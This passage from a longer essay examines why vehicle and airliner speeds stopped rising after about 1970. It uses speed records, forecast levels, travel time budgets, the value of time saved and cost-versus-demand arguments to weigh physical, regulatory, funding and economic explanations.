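1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

For 100 flights this comes to 5.2, so the record would probably rise about four times without any improvement in the aircraft.

In the Atlantic crossing data that AI Impacts compiled, Columbus's second voyage, in 1493, was so much faster than his first that it counts as 1,465 years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts thinks the difference was probably due to luck and experience. It also searched a database of more than 36,000 voyages by slave ships and found only three that set speed records, all so fast that it suspected errors or unusual ships. Errors in those three entries would barely change the average speed across the database, but they would make all of its speed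 records wrong.

The Atlantic series also changes what it measures. From 1841 to 1909 it follows the Blue Riband, an unofficial honour for the fastest passenger liner in regular service. In 1919 it switches to a flight by two men in a converted bomber, and in 1974 to a flight by a military reconnaissance jet. Part of the jump in 1919 therefore comes from comparing a liner carrying paying passengers with a one-off flight. Airlines did not begin regular transatlantic passenger flights by aeroplane until 1939.

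Speed records also depend on how hard people try to break them, so a record may stand because nobody is trying. Shipping companies competed for the Blue Riband, but AI Impacts found little sign of similar effort in the later jet era. The captain who set the subsonic record in 1979 seems to have decided to attempt it only shortly beforehand.

### The ladder of forecast levels

Hetman reprinted a list, adapted from a book edited by the forecaster James Bright, of seven things a technological forecast might predict. He included it because people "loosely and thoughtlessly intermingled" scientific findings, engineering, adoption and social effects. The same confusion arises when people compare AI demonstrations with AI in everyday use.

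1. Scientists will acquire a certain understanding of nature.
2. Engineers will demonstrate a new capability, for example in a laboratory.
3. Somebody will build a full-scale prototype and try it in the field.
4. The technology will enter its first operational or commercial use.
5. Many people will adopt it, as measured by units in use, output or sales.
6. Its use will have certain social and economic consequences.
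7. Future conditions will require a new technical capability.

The last item is a forecast of need, so it doesn't belong in the same sequence as the others. The first five form an ordered scale on which the speeds of the 1960s can be placed, although some placements are debatable.

| Vehicle | Speed | Level by 1970 | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 707 and similar jets | 557 mph | 5, wide adoption | Still the normal speed |
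| F-4 fighter | Mach 2.2 | 5, wide adoption | Newer fighters no faster, or only slightly |
| SR-71 | Mach 3.3 | 4, operational use | Retired in the 1990s |
| Concorde | Mach 2 | 3, prototype | Level 4 from 1976 to 2003 |
| XB-70 bomber | Mach 3.1 | 3, prototype | Cancelled |
| X-15 | Mach 6.7 | 2, demonstration | No crewed successor |
| Crewed orbital spacecraft | 17,400 mph | 3, field trials | Level 4 from the 1970s, serving space stations |
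| Apollo | 24,791 mph | 4, operational use | Ended in 1972 |
| Scramjet aircraft flying to orbit | Mach 25 | 1, scientific understanding | Small scramjets reached level 2 in 2002 |

No vehicle much faster than Mach 2 has ever been widely adopted. Even placing the F-4 on level 5 is generous, since pilots rarely used its top speed. The forecasters who expected routine hypersonic and orbital travel were predicting level 5 from data points mostly at levels 2 to 4. A chart of speed against time leaves out sales and the number of units in use, so it could not show them how likely the remaining steps were.

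The forecasters had a good precedent in the jet engine. The first jet aircraft flew in 1939, the Comet entered airline service in 1952, and jets were carrying large numbers of passengers by the early 1960s. It was natural to expect other prototypes to reach general use after about twenty years too.

Jets spread only after they became economical. The Comet was much faster than the propeller airliners of 1952, but it cost more to run and moved fewer passengers per hour. Rosenberg and colleagues call it a "false start" and find that airlines adopted new types only when these cut costs or brought some other benefit. The 707 combined higher speed with more capacity and lower costs, while Concorde's only advantage was speed.

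Developing an airliner took as little as six months in 1917, but seven or eight years by the 1970s. Rosenberg and colleagues add that the total roughly doubles if it includes developing the underlying technology.

### Average travel speed after 1970

People kept travelling farther after vehicles stopped getting faster. In Schäfer's data, which cover cars, buses, railways and aircraft in 11 world regions, the average person travelled 1,400 km a year in 1950 and 5,500 km in 2000. Earlier estimates are about 1,800 km for 1960 and 4,200 km for 1990. Together the four figures imply growth of 2.5 percent a year in the 1950s, 2.9 percent from 1960 to 1990, and 2.7 percent in the 1990s, with no sign of a break around 1970.

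These distances imply higher speeds only if people did not spend much more time travelling, and Schäfer has no time-use data for 1950. But even if North Americans had travelled for only 50 minutes a day in 1950, their average speed would have been 36 km/h, far below the 58 km/h of 2000.

The world average speed has to be estimated because the data leave out walking. In 1950 the average person covered less than 4 km a day in vehicles and presumably spent most of their travel time walking. If people travelled for 1.2 hours a day, walked at 5 km/h, and rode in vehicles at 25 km/h in 1950 and 35 km/h in 2000, the average speed of all travel roughly doubled, from about 8 to 16 km/h. Distance by vehicle grew almost fourfold over the same period.

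Average speed can rise while every vehicle stays as fast as before:

average speed = s₁v₁ + s₂v₂ + s₃v₃ + …

where each s is the share of travel time spent on one means of transport and v is its speed. Ausubel and colleagues find that the average American car has covered 9,000 to 10,000 miles a year since 1935, in about an hour a day, so its average speed has stayed near 40 km/h. The gains came from people switching from walking, buses and slow trains to cars, and from cars to aircraft.

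Shifting a little travel time from cars to aircraft adds a lot of distance. Schäfer estimates that American domestic flights average about 660 km/h from airport to airport, but only 260 km/h from door to door. Even at the door-to-door speed, replacing one minute a day in a car at 40 km/h with one minute of air travel adds 3.7 km to the average daily distance, about 5 percent of what North Americans covered in 2000. One minute a day is six hours a year, or roughly one return trip by air. North Americans spent only about two minutes a day on aircraft and high-speed trains in 2000.

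This growth has slowed in rich countries. American motor vehicle travel was about 10,000 miles per person in 2000 and peaked soon afterwards, according to Planetizen's *Our World Accelerated*. Litman's *Current Mobility Trends* reports that per-person vehicle travel has peaked in most developed countries, partly because populations are ageing. In 2000, people in industrialised regions travelled five times as far as people in the developing world, so poorer countries had much more room to grow.

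### Choosing a measure

An airline sells seats on a route, so engineers and economists often measure an airliner by capacity multiplied by speed. The National Academies' *Securing the Future of U.S. Air Transportation* (2003) uses payload times block speed, the average speed from gate to gate. Nakicenovic's *Transportation and Energy Systems in the U.S.* (1987) uses passenger-kilometres per hour.

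| Aircraft | Passengers | km/h | Passenger-km per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| DC-3 (1935) | 21 | 350 | 7,400 |
| Boeing 747 (1969) | 500 | 1,000 | 500,000 |
| Concorde (1976) | 100 | 2,180 | 218,000 |
| Airbus A380 (2007) | 555 | about 900 | 500,000 |
| Airbus A350 (2015) | 280 | 902 | 253,000 |

The first two rows use Nakicenovic's own rounded figures, which favor the 747. The 747 had 24 times the capacity of the DC-3 but was less than three times as fast. By this measure, Concorde was less than half as productive as the 747, and Nakicenovic calculated that it would have needed another 150 seats to compete.

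Extrapolation was also unreliable with a better measure, passenger-kilometres per hour. Nakicenovic fitted a logistic curve to the most productive airliners and estimated a ceiling of about 1,200 passengers at subsonic speed, which the industry might approach by the end of the century. He expected a smaller long-range aircraft to fail. But the A380 only equalled his figure for the 747, and Airbus stopped making it in 2021, while airlines have bought thousands of smaller long-range aircraft such as the 777, 787 and A350. The measure leaves out fuel and the difficulty of filling 500 seats on one flight.

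Cost per seat-mile reflects some improvements that a chart of speed leaves out. Rosenberg and colleagues find that the inflation-adjusted cost fell from 13.4 cents for a small Fokker airliner in 1928 to 0.93 cents for the DC-8 jet, a 14-fold improvement. Part of the reduction came after aircraft entered service. Maintenance costs for one early jet engine, the Pratt & Whitney JT3D, fell to about 30 percent of their initial level within a decade, largely because airlines learned how rarely the engine needed a full overhaul.

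*Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (Magee, Basnet and colleagues, 2014) covers 28 fields and treats the choice of measure as a problem to settle before fitting any trend. *Dependence of technological improvement on artifact interactions* (2016), which draws on such data, defines performance as useful output divided by a resource the user cares about, such as cost, volume or mass. The choice of resource may matter less than it seems, because *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (2017) reports similar yearly rates of improvement whichever resource researchers use.

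The growth rates range from 3 to 65 percent a year across fields. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017) lists aircraft transport at 12.2 percent. That is close to the 13.2 percent a year between the DC-3 and the 747 in Nakicenovic's figures, but by his measure the productivity of the best airliner has hardly risen since 1969. Readers can miss a plateau if they see only a single growth rate and most of the data come from before the plateau.

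Cost data can record setbacks, since costs can rise, but they have a selection effect too. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) tested forecasts for 51 products and technologies by using only the data available at past dates to predict later costs that were already known. Such a test needs years of cost and production figures, which exist only for products that stayed in production, so it excludes Concorde and most of the faster vehicles on the forecasters' charts.

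## Travel time budgets and the value of going faster

Travel distances kept growing after 1970 although vehicles had stopped getting faster. Yacov Zahavi, a transport analyst who worked at the World Bank in the 1970s, explained this with his finding that people on average spend a little over an hour a day travelling, whatever means of transport they have. If so, faster transport lets them travel farther but does not reduce their travel time.

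### Zahavi's two budgets

Planners call this roughly constant hour the travel time budget. Zahavi added a travel money budget: households with a car spent about 10 to 11 percent of their income on travel, and households without one spent 3 to 5 percent. A person who travels T hours at average speed v, at a cost of c per kilometre, spends M = c · v · T. The average speed is therefore

v = M / (T · c)

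*Marchetti constant* (2016), a blog post, gives an equivalent version, which it calls Zahavi's "fundamental equation of travel demand".

A faster vehicle raises people's average speed only if they can afford the extra kilometres they would travel in the same time. Someone who earns $40,000 a year and spends 12 percent of it on 400 hours of travel has $12 to spend per hour. At 30 cents per kilometre, that pays for an average speed of 40 km/h. To average 80 km/h with the same hours and the same share of income, this person needs either twice the income or a price of 15 cents per kilometre.

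Marchetti (1994), in *Anthropological Invariants in Travel Behavior*, credited Zahavi with the one-hour daily travel budget, although many people now call it Marchetti's constant. Marchetti, a physicist, thought it came from instinct and that people want the largest territory they can reach but also want to sleep at home. Walking at 5 km/h for half an hour each way gives a radius of 2.5 km and an area of about 20 square kilometres. The land around Greek villages averages 22 square kilometres, and he found no walled city before 1800 more than 5 km across. Berlin's radius then grew from 2.5 km to about 20 km as trams, underground trains and cars arrived.

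These examples are suggestive but weak. Marchetti did not measure how long the villagers travelled, and the size of a village's land also depends on soil and terrain. He adds that even prisoners serving life sentences walk an hour a day, but prison rules commonly set the length of outdoor exercise.

### Is the average really constant?

*TTB or not TTB, that is the question* (Mokhtarian and Chen, 2004) reviewed more than two dozen studies and concluded that travel time is not constant, except perhaps in averages over very large populations. Surveys of twelve countries in 1965–66 had found national averages from 39 to 90 minutes a day, which the survey researchers called a "remarkably narrow range".

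Repeated surveys of the same place also gave mixed results. Travel time stayed about the same in Minneapolis–Saint Paul from 1970 to 1990, but rose in the Kyoto–Osaka–Kobe region from 1970 to 2000. In the San Francisco Bay Area it rose from 52 minutes per person in 1965 to 64 in 1981, then fell to 62 in 1990.

Zahavi averaged travel time over travellers, meaning people who made at least one motorised trip, because the average over everyone was less stable. Mokhtarian and Chen object that this amounts to choosing the result that fits. American figures in *Emerging Travel Behavior Insights From 2024 National Surveys and Count Data* (Polzin, Batur and Pendyala, 2025) show how much the choice matters. The last row of the table is the first row divided by the second.

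| | 2003 | 2019 | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes of travel per person per day | 75.3 | 69.4 | 48.4 | 61.0 |
| Share of people who made a trip that day | 86.5% | 81.4% | 68.2% | 75.6% |
| Minutes per person who made a trip | 87 | 85 | 71 | 81 |

Between 2003 and 2024, travel time fell by 19 percent per person but by only 7 percent per traveller. A supporter of the time budget could cite the 7 percent figure, and a critic could cite the 19 percent figure.

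Hunter-Batal, Fajzel and colleagues (2025) give the best recent defence of the travel time budget in *Energy use per hour is key determinant of future transport energy consumption*. They combined surveys from 43 countries with 4.4 billion people and found that people travel for an average of 1.3 hours a day, including about ten minutes of travel done as paid work, such as driving a bus. National averages ran from 0.8 hours in Morocco to 1.8 in South Korea, so they call the figure a central tendency rather than a constant.

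But they found no significant relationship between a country's income and its travel time. Time spent on farming, by contrast, falls from about 1.5 hours per person a day in poor countries to a couple of minutes in the richest. If people mainly used faster transport to save time, travel time should fall with income too. The lack of a relationship is good evidence for the part of Zahavi's claim that matters most here, although the surveys all date from before the pandemic.

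### Individual travellers

Average travel time can be stable even if individuals do not keep to a budget. In *On commuting duration and the daily travel time budget*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues analysed a week of GPS-based travel diaries from 2,240 residents of the Paris region, who averaged 92.5 minutes of travel a day. If each person had a fixed daily total, every extra minute of one-way commuting would remove two minutes of other travel on a workday. Each extra minute removed only 0.2 minutes, so people with long commutes travelled more in total.

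Other location data give similar results. *Women's mobility networks enable more efficient travel* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.72 between the logarithms of the distance people travel in a month and the time they spend travelling. If individuals kept to a strict time budget, the correlation would be near zero. *Glassy dynamics of metropolitan human mobility frozen near the gravitational equilibrium* (2026) uses smartphone records to estimate the average Tokyo commute at 39.9 minutes one way, so commuting alone takes these workers about 80 minutes a day.

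The pandemic was a harder test of the travel time budget. *Trends in Twin Cities Travel Behavior, 1970–2023* (Levinson, 2026) covers Minneapolis–Saint Paul, one of the places Zahavi had studied. On days when they worked, adults there travelled for 70.5 minutes in 1970, 90.7 in 2019 and 54.4 in 2023. Survey methods changed a lot after 1970, but much less between 2019 and 2023, when travel time fell by 36 minutes. In the same period, the share of employed adults who did some work from home on the survey day rose from 28 to 55 percent. Workers did not use the time they saved on commuting to travel elsewhere.

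### Forecasts based on the time budget

Schafer and Victor (2000), in *The future mobility of the world population*, assumed that people would keep travelling 1.1 hours a day and spending a predictable share of their income on it. As incomes rose, people would therefore spend more on travel and cover more distance, shifting to faster transport to stay within the same daily travel time. They projected that the average American would travel 58,000 km a year by 2050, 2.6 times as far as when they made the forecast. An earlier paper, Schafer and Victor (1999), *Global passenger travel*, projected that aircraft and fast trains would become the main means of travel in every industrialised region by 2050, while car travel declined.

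Schäfer later projected that world travel would triple from 33 trillion passenger-kilometres in 2000 to 105 trillion in 2050. North Americans would cover 140 km a day, twice as far as in 2000, by spending 12 minutes a day in aircraft and fast trains instead of two. If they were willing to travel for 1.5 hours a day instead of 1.2, they would need less speed, and the fastest modes would cover 44 percent of the distance instead of 55 percent.

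This growth did not require faster airliners. As an extreme case, Schäfer imagined people spending all 1.2 hours of their daily travel time at 660 km/h, the speed of American domestic flights. They would cover 289,000 km a year, eleven times the North American figure for 2000.

So far, Americans are not on course for the projected growth. According to SSTI's *Driving trips are dropping, especially among young people* (2025), people aged 30 to 59 travelled about 35 miles a day in 2001 and 20 in 2022. The 2022 survey came soon after the worst of the pandemic, so it probably exaggerates the decline.

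Others used the same hour to predict much faster vehicles. Ausubel and colleagues shared Marchetti's view that people instinctively try to enlarge their territory, and both men expected the next major form of transport to be the maglev, a train that magnets lift and drive. Marchetti imagined one running from Casablanca to Paris in a tube with most of the air removed, speeding up at half the acceleration of gravity for the first half of the trip and slowing down for the second. The journey time is

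t = 2√(d / a)

where d is the distance and a the acceleration. For 1,900 km this gives about 20 minutes, as Marchetti said. The train would reach 11,000 km/h (6,900 mph) halfway, about 50 percent faster than the X-15. He also thought that Mach 7 airliners could help turn the world into a single city. In 1987 Nakicenovic had suggested a hypersonic airliner for 200 to 250 passengers as a possible strategy for the early 2000s.

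Airliner speeds had been flat for decades when Marchetti wrote, but the time budget gave him no reason to expect that to continue. If people always want to cover more territory within a fixed travel time, they always want more speed. This reasoning leaves out the cost of each kilometre, on which the speed people get also depends in Zahavi's equation.

### A door-to-door example

Passengers care about the whole journey, including the trip to the airport, security, boarding and the trip at the other end. If these take g hours, the total is

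t = g + d / v

where d is the distance flown and v the cruise speed. The table assumes a 5,500 km flight, roughly London to New York, with four hours on the ground.

| Cruise speed (km/h) | Hours in the air | Hours door to door | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900, ordinary airliner | 6.1 | 10.1 | – |
| 1,800, about Mach 1.7 | 3.1 | 7.1 | 3.1 |
| 2,100, about Mach 2 | 2.6 | 6.6 | 3.5 |
| 5,300, about Mach 5 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
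| Instant flight | 0 | 4.0 | 6.1 |

Flying 2.3 times as fast saves about a third of the total time. An ordinary airliner would save as much if passengers spent half an hour on the ground instead of four hours. Going from Mach 2 to Mach 5 saves another 1.6 hours, less than half of what the first increase saved.

The faster aircraft saves a larger share of journey time on longer flights. It saves only 38 minutes, or 12 percent of the journey, on a 1,000 km flight, and 7 hours, or 43 percent, on an 11,000 km flight. However, Concorde could not fly 11,000 km without stopping to refuel.

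### What an hour saved is worth

Economists estimate the value of time from choices between a fast, expensive option and a slow, cheap one. A driver who pays a $5 toll to save 15 minutes values time at at least $20 an hour. Economists also survey people about hypothetical choices. For business trips, they usually value an hour at what the employer pays for an hour of work. The US Department of Transportation's standard values are 70 percent of hourly income for personal travel between cities and the full hourly wage, including benefits, for business travel.

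The most a traveller should pay for a faster flight is the value of an hour multiplied by the hours saved. For the 3.5 hours in the example, the limits are:

| Traveller | Value of an hour | Highest extra fare, one way |
|---|---|---|
| Holidaymaker earning $40 an hour | $28 | about $100 |
| Business traveller costing $100 an hour | $100 | about $350 |
| Executive costing $500 an hour | $500 | about $1,750 |

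By the earlier London–New York estimates, Concorde burned about 430 kg more fuel per seat than a modern airliner. At $800 a tonne, the extra fuel costs about $340, more than three times what the holidaymaker would pay for the time saved and nearly all of what the ordinary business traveller would pay. Only the executive would pay enough to also cover the higher costs of maintenance and the aircraft itself. Choosing a $10,000 Concorde round trip over a $1,000 economy ticket made sense for someone who valued time at about $1,300 an hour, although people who already flew first class would have paid a smaller premium.

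Some saved hours are worth more than the average. Marchetti pointed out that European business travellers paid very high air fares to sleep at home. In the example, a return trip takes 20 hours at 900 km/h and 13 hours at 2,100 km/h, so only the faster aircraft leaves time for a meeting on the same day. An hour saved on an overnight flight may be worth much less, because the passenger could have slept through it.

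The time budget seems to conflict with this way of counting, since people who save time on each trip may spend it on more trips. Mokhtarian and Chen think the two ideas are compatible because people go farther when a better destination is worth the extra travel. Two return trips a year at 900 km/h take 40 hours, and at 2,100 km/h a traveller could make three in the same time. But the traveller would need a third ticket, and each ticket would cost more than before, so people would often have time for the third trip but be unable to afford it.

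### Telecommunication as a substitute

Marchetti did not expect telecommunication to reduce travel. In French data going back to the nineteenth century, the number of messages and the distance people travelled had grown together. He thought this was because people with larger territories have more contacts whom they cannot easily visit on foot. Schäfer also judged in 2007 that telecommunication was unlikely to hold back the growth of travel over the next fifty years.

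Everyday travel in the United States, however, has declined. Polzin and colleagues report that 7.8 percent of full-time American workers worked from home on a given working day in 2019 and 20.1 percent in 2024. Americans made 4.2 trips a day in 2003, 3.5 in 2019 and 2.9 in 2024, so part of the decline came before the pandemic. Speroni and Taylor (2025), in *Americans are Spending More Time at Home and Traveling Less Post-Pandemic*, likewise describe the pandemic as speeding up an existing trend.

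Long-distance travel has held up better, and world air traffic passed its 2019 level in 2024. Video calls are a poor replacement for holidays and family visits but a much better one for business meetings. Business travellers are also the ones who might pay enough for supersonic speed, since holidaymakers would pay only about $100 extra for a faster flight. Cheap video calls arrived about three decades after airliners stopped getting faster, so they are a bigger problem for Boom Supersonic's planned Overture than they were for Concorde.

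## Which constraint ended the rise in speed

Writers have blamed the plateau on physical limits, the rising cost of speed, regulation and noise, weak demand, and the loss of Cold War funding. Each of these affected at least one kind of vehicle. But airliners, military aircraft and spacecraft had different owners and followed different rules, and their speeds all levelled off between 1958 and 1976. A good explanation should therefore apply to more than one of them.

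The ratings in the table are judgements. "Strong" means that the cause alone could probably have stopped that class from getting faster.

| | Physical limits | Cost of speed | Regulation and noise | Weak demand | Loss of state funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary airliners | Some | Strong | None | Some | None |
| Supersonic airliners | Some | Strong | Some | Strong | Some |
| Military aircraft | Some | Strong | None | Strong | Weak |
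| Spaceplanes | Some | Strong | None | Some | Strong |
| Crewed spacecraft | Strong | Strong | None | Strong | Some |

One way to test an explanation is to find a case where the supposed cause was missing. If speed levelled off there anyway, something else was enough to stop the rise.

### Physical limits

Vaclav Smil, a Canadian scholar of energy and technology, is the best-known writer to stress physical and practical limits. In *Speed* (2025) he describes supersonic flight as "rightly unsuccessful". He criticizes Blake Scholl of Boom Supersonic, who hopes eventually to fly people "anywhere in the world in four hours for 100 bucks". Smil calculates that covering the longest distance, 20,000 km, in that time would require Mach 4.7, nearly 50 percent faster than the SR-71.

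The price is even less realistic than the speed. At the rate a modern airliner burns fuel between London and New York, a 20,000 km flight would use about 450 kg per seat. At $800 a tonne, the fuel alone would cost $360, more than the $100 fare, even at today's speeds.

Smil calculates in *Moore's Curse* (IEEE Spectrum) that intercontinental travel sped up by 5.6 percent a year, from 35 km/h on the ocean liners of 1900 to 885 km/h on the Boeing 707 in 1958, and has stayed at about that speed since. He argues more broadly that progress in electronics has given people false expectations of other technologies, most of which improve by only 1.5 to 3 percent a year. Coyle, in *Growth and civilisation*, summarises one of Smil's books as arguing that physics makes almost everything follow a logistic curve toward a ceiling. Even if that is right, a forecaster still has to estimate the ceiling, and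 Lenz's logistic curve for combat aircraft put it eight times too high.

UBC's *The Jevons Paradox* gives the simplest physical explanation for airliners, that they have stayed at about 900 km/h since 1960 only because drag rises steeply near the speed of sound. But higher speeds were physically possible. Concorde crossed that drag peak and carried passengers at Mach 2 for 27 years, the SR-71 flew faster still, and spacecraft had reached orbital speed by 1961. The closest case to a speed fixed by physics is the return from the Moon, where gravity determines the speed almost completely.

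These cases show that there is no absolute barrier at the speed of today's airliners, but physics may still be the reason that speed is expensive, which is the more defensible part of Smil's view. American Affairs' *Technological Stagnation Is a Choice*, a hostile review of his 2023 book on failed inventions, accepts that drag raises the costs of supersonic airliners and requires them to have narrow cabins, but argues that they also faced sustained political opposition and alarmist press coverage.

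### Regulation and energy policy

J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist who has worked mainly on nanotechnology, makes the most ambitious case against regulation. In *Where Is My Flying Car?*, he argues that the forecasts from the 1950s and 1960s that failed, such as flying cars, tended to be the ones that depended on people having ever more energy. Energy use per American had grown by about 2 percent a year since George Washington's time, a trend he calls the Henry Adams curve after the historian who described it. The curve went flat in the 1970s, and money and talent then moved into fields such as computing, where energy mattered less.

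Hall blames the change on a culture that had become hostile to energy, which he calls "ergophobia", and on the rules and lawsuits that followed. He sees "no technological or economic reason" why people don't have flying cars, and points out that by 1933 an American company had built an aircraft that could land vertically, fold its rotor blades and drive on streets. The Roots of Progress' mostly admiring review, *Progress, stagnation, and flying cars*, adds that Hall learned to fly and modelled the engineering trade-offs himself.

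Hall is right that fast travel uses a lot of energy. A return trip on Concorde burned about 1.1 tonnes of cruise fuel per seat. That fuel contains about 13,000 kilowatt-hours, roughly a sixth of the energy an average American now uses in a year for all purposes. If energy use per person had kept growing by 2 percent a year since 1975, it would now be about 2.7 times its 1975 level, and a Concorde trip would be a much smaller share of it.

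Speeds stopped rising while American energy use was still growing, and before the ban on overland supersonic flight and the oil embargo, which both came in 1973. Airliner cruise speeds levelled off in 1958. The three fastest military aircraft all first flew in 1964, the X-15 set its record in 1967, and Apollo 10 flew in 1969. Conversely, the official air speed record nearly tripled between the world wars, a period when energy use per person had also levelled off, according to a reader's comment on Robin Hanson's post *Elois Ate Your Flying Car*.

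Cheap energy would not have saved Concorde either. Fuel made up less than a fifth of its fares, so even with free fuel, a ticket would have cost several times as much as one on an ordinary airliner.

Supersonic service in the Soviet Union did not face American regulators, lawyers or environmental campaigners. Aeroflot flew the Tu-144 over land between Moscow and Alma-Ata but ended the service after 55 passenger flights, so permission to fly supersonically over land was not enough to make a service last. The Tu-144 had serious technical faults, however, so its failure doesn't show that a better aircraft would also have failed.

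Passenger ships stopped getting faster even though the industry had plenty of freedom to build. Human Progress' *Cruise Ships Keep Breaking Records* treats ships as a natural experiment in what engineers can do away from the rules that apply on land. The largest passenger ships have grown by 1.59 percent a year in tonnage since 1858, nearly twice as fast as the tallest buildings have grown in height over a similar period. But the liner *United States* crossed the Atlantic at more than 35 knots in 1952, while the largest cruise ships today travel at about 22.

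None of these tests fully rules out regulation as a cause. The overland ban may well have prevented supersonic business jets, and lawsuits may have held back small private aircraft, which are closer to Hall's main subject than airliners are. A 2020 review, also titled *Where Is My Flying Car?*, quotes his complaint about "regulatory ossification" but argues for the simpler explanation that flying is difficult, uses a lot of energy and ends in catastrophe when it goes wrong. Hall concedes that flying cars would require a completely new air traffic system, since the United States has about 200,000 aircraft and close to 300 million cars.

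### Cold War funding

Governments paid for nearly every vehicle that set a speed record after 1945. The end of that support could explain why speed stopped rising, and NASA's budget did begin to fall in 1966.

The Cold War lasted until about 1991, though, and its later decades are a useful test. American defence spending rose by more than a third after inflation between 1980 and 1987. It paid for the B-1B bomber, which was slower than its 1970s prototype, for subsonic stealth aircraft, and for the National Aero-Space Plane, which never flew. Britain and France kept funding Concorde until it entered service, but most airlines refused to buy it.

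More money could have produced a few faster vehicles, such as the Boeing 2707. But Boom Supersonic argues that the government chose the 2707's size and speed "for glory, not practicality", so the plane would probably have found few buyers. Even the planned Mars flight would barely have raised the speed record.

Hall holds nearly the opposite view of public money. The Roots of Progress quotes him as finding it "suspicious" that civilian federal research funding grew just as technology slowed down. The speed record is poor support for his view, because Apollo, a civilian federal programme, paid for its last increase. In a passage quoted in Hanson's post, Hall also suggests that nuclear weapons protected countries so well that their economic and political strength mattered less. But radar, missiles and stealth improved enormously, when they should have stagnated too if this protection had weakened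 the drive to improve military technology in general.

State funding explains the steep rise between 1947 and 1969 better than it explains the plateau. For about twenty years, two rival governments paid far more for speed than any traveller would have, and the record has not risen since they stopped.

### Cost and demand

Carl Feynman argued for an economic limit in a mailing-list exchange with Michael Lorrey. Lorrey wrote that technology has no limit except the speed of light, and blamed the overland ban and the oil embargo for slowing air travel. Feynman (1997), in *thechnology*, replied that technology is also limited by "what people are willing to pay for". He gave canals, railways and paved roads as other systems that had grown exponentially in the United States until they saturated their markets or became too expensive to extend. He thought governments had produced Concorde by trying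 to continue the speed curve past the point where it was feasible.

Mark Drela, an aeronautics professor at MIT, agrees about ordinary airliners. In MIT School of Engineering's *Why hasn’t commercial air travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?* he names fuel economy as the main reason. Supersonic airliners also have drawbacks at low speed. American Heritage's *Why America Has No Concorde* explains that their shape means they need longer runways and more powerful, noisier engines to take off.

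Cost and demand work together, and a little calculus shows how. A trip of distance d takes d/v hours at speed v, so raising the speed by one unit saves about d/v² hours. Suppose an hour is worth w dollars to the traveller and each extra unit of speed adds c dollars to the fare. Going faster is worthwhile until

w · d / v² = c

which gives a best speed of

v = √(w · d / c)

The holidaymaker from the earlier example values an hour at $28. The table shows how much another 100 km/h would be worth to them on a 5,500 km flight.

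| Starting speed (km/h) | Time saved | Value to the holidaymaker |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 37 minutes | $17 |
| 2,100 | 7 minutes | $3.30 |
| 5,300 | 1 minute | $0.54 |

Speed would therefore tend to level off even if each extra 100 km/h always cost the same. The value of an hour would have to quadruple for the best speed to double. If incomes grow by 2 percent a year and c stays constant, the best speed grows by only 1 percent a year. For it to grow by 5.6 percent a year, as intercontinental travel did until 1958, c would also have to fall by about 9 percent a year. Replacing ships with aircraft, and propellers with jets, could lower c that quickly for a while. But from 1958 onward c rose with speed, first because of the drag peak near Mach 1 and then because of wave drag and heat.

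Anyone can say afterwards that a failed product had too little demand, so this explanation needs evidence that doesn't depend on the failure. Such evidence exists for airliners. Economists have measured what travellers pay to save time, and by 1962 Boeing's engineers had calculated the shrinking benefit of higher speeds. Air forces are a harder test, since they don't sell tickets and have bought some extremely expensive machines. They still stopped pursuing higher top speeds when missiles, satellites, radar and stealth served their purposes better.

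Even the fastest business jets cruise below Mach 1, although rich private buyers should be the last to give up on speed. The economic test fails here because the ban on supersonic flight over land affected these buyers most, and nobody yet knows whether cost or regulation has mattered more to them.

*Nothing Lasts Forever* (2011), an essay about the future of computing, attributes the plateau to a combination of sonic booms, fuel use and the weakness of hot materials. That list is accurate, but the constraints did not affect all vehicles equally. Booms kept supersonic airliners off routes over land, heat limited the SR-71's engine, and fuel use was a problem for nearly every vehicle. The explanation that covers the most cases is that going faster came to cost more than customers, including governments, thought it was worth. Most of that cost came from physical limits, while regulation reduced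 the benefit on some routes.

### What the envelope method left out

An envelope curve has no term for cost, so it could not show any of this. A faster successor could take over only if engineers could build it and customers preferred it to the existing vehicle at the price. Forecasters assumed that being able to build it was enough.

The shift from ocean liners to airliners met that condition. Both carried paying passengers across the Atlantic, and by the end of the 1950s most passengers chose to fly. But airline passengers could not switch from a Boeing 707 to an Apollo capsule, so the capsule brought in no fares to pay for something faster. Forecasters nevertheless put both on one curve, treating the capsule as the next step after the airliner.

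Forecasters who extended the speed curve also implicitly assumed that state funding would keep growing. NASA's share of federal spending rose from 0.9 percent in 1961 to 4.4 percent in 1966. If it had kept growing by the same percentage each year, it would have reached 100 percent in about 1976, so the growth had to slow within a few years.

### Ayres's change of mind

Robert Ayres, once the leading defender of envelope curves, later came to see progress differently. His *The Industry-Technology Life Cycle* (1987) describes long periods in which engineers are stuck behind a barrier, followed by a breakthrough and a rush of improvements until the next barrier. Research yields the most just after a breakthrough, then yields less as engineers use up the good ideas.

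He distinguishes barriers that nobody can see in advance from goals that look closer than they are. Supersonic flight is one of his examples of a hidden barrier. He writes that people expected speed to rise smoothly with engine power until they found that the power required increases sharply near Mach 1. This barrier describes the airliner plateau fairly well, but it doesn't explain why speed records stopped rising, because pilots passed Mach 1 in 1947 and later flew at more than six times that speed.

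Ayres's history of steelmaking is more helpful for understanding speed records. Refining iron into steel in large quantities requires a furnace at about 1,540°C, so raising a furnace from 1,500°C to 1,550°C was worth far more than raising it from 1,300°C to 1,350°C or adding another 50 degrees afterward. Spaceflight has a similar threshold at orbital speed. At 16,000 mph a capsule soon falls back to Earth, at 17,400 mph it stays up, and going faster adds nothing for a crew that wants to remain in low orbit. A smooth curve through the speed records doesn't show that some speeds are worth far more than others.

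Ayres cites a study of oil refining to show that progress becomes more expensive. The first process for breaking heavy oil into petrol, in 1913, cost $92,000 to develop. Its three main successors cost $7 million, $11 million and $15 million, and improved performance by 22, 35 and 25 percent. Each percentage point of improvement therefore cost about $320,000, $310,000 and $590,000 respectively, before allowing for inflation. The cost rose overall, but less steadily than Ayres suggests.

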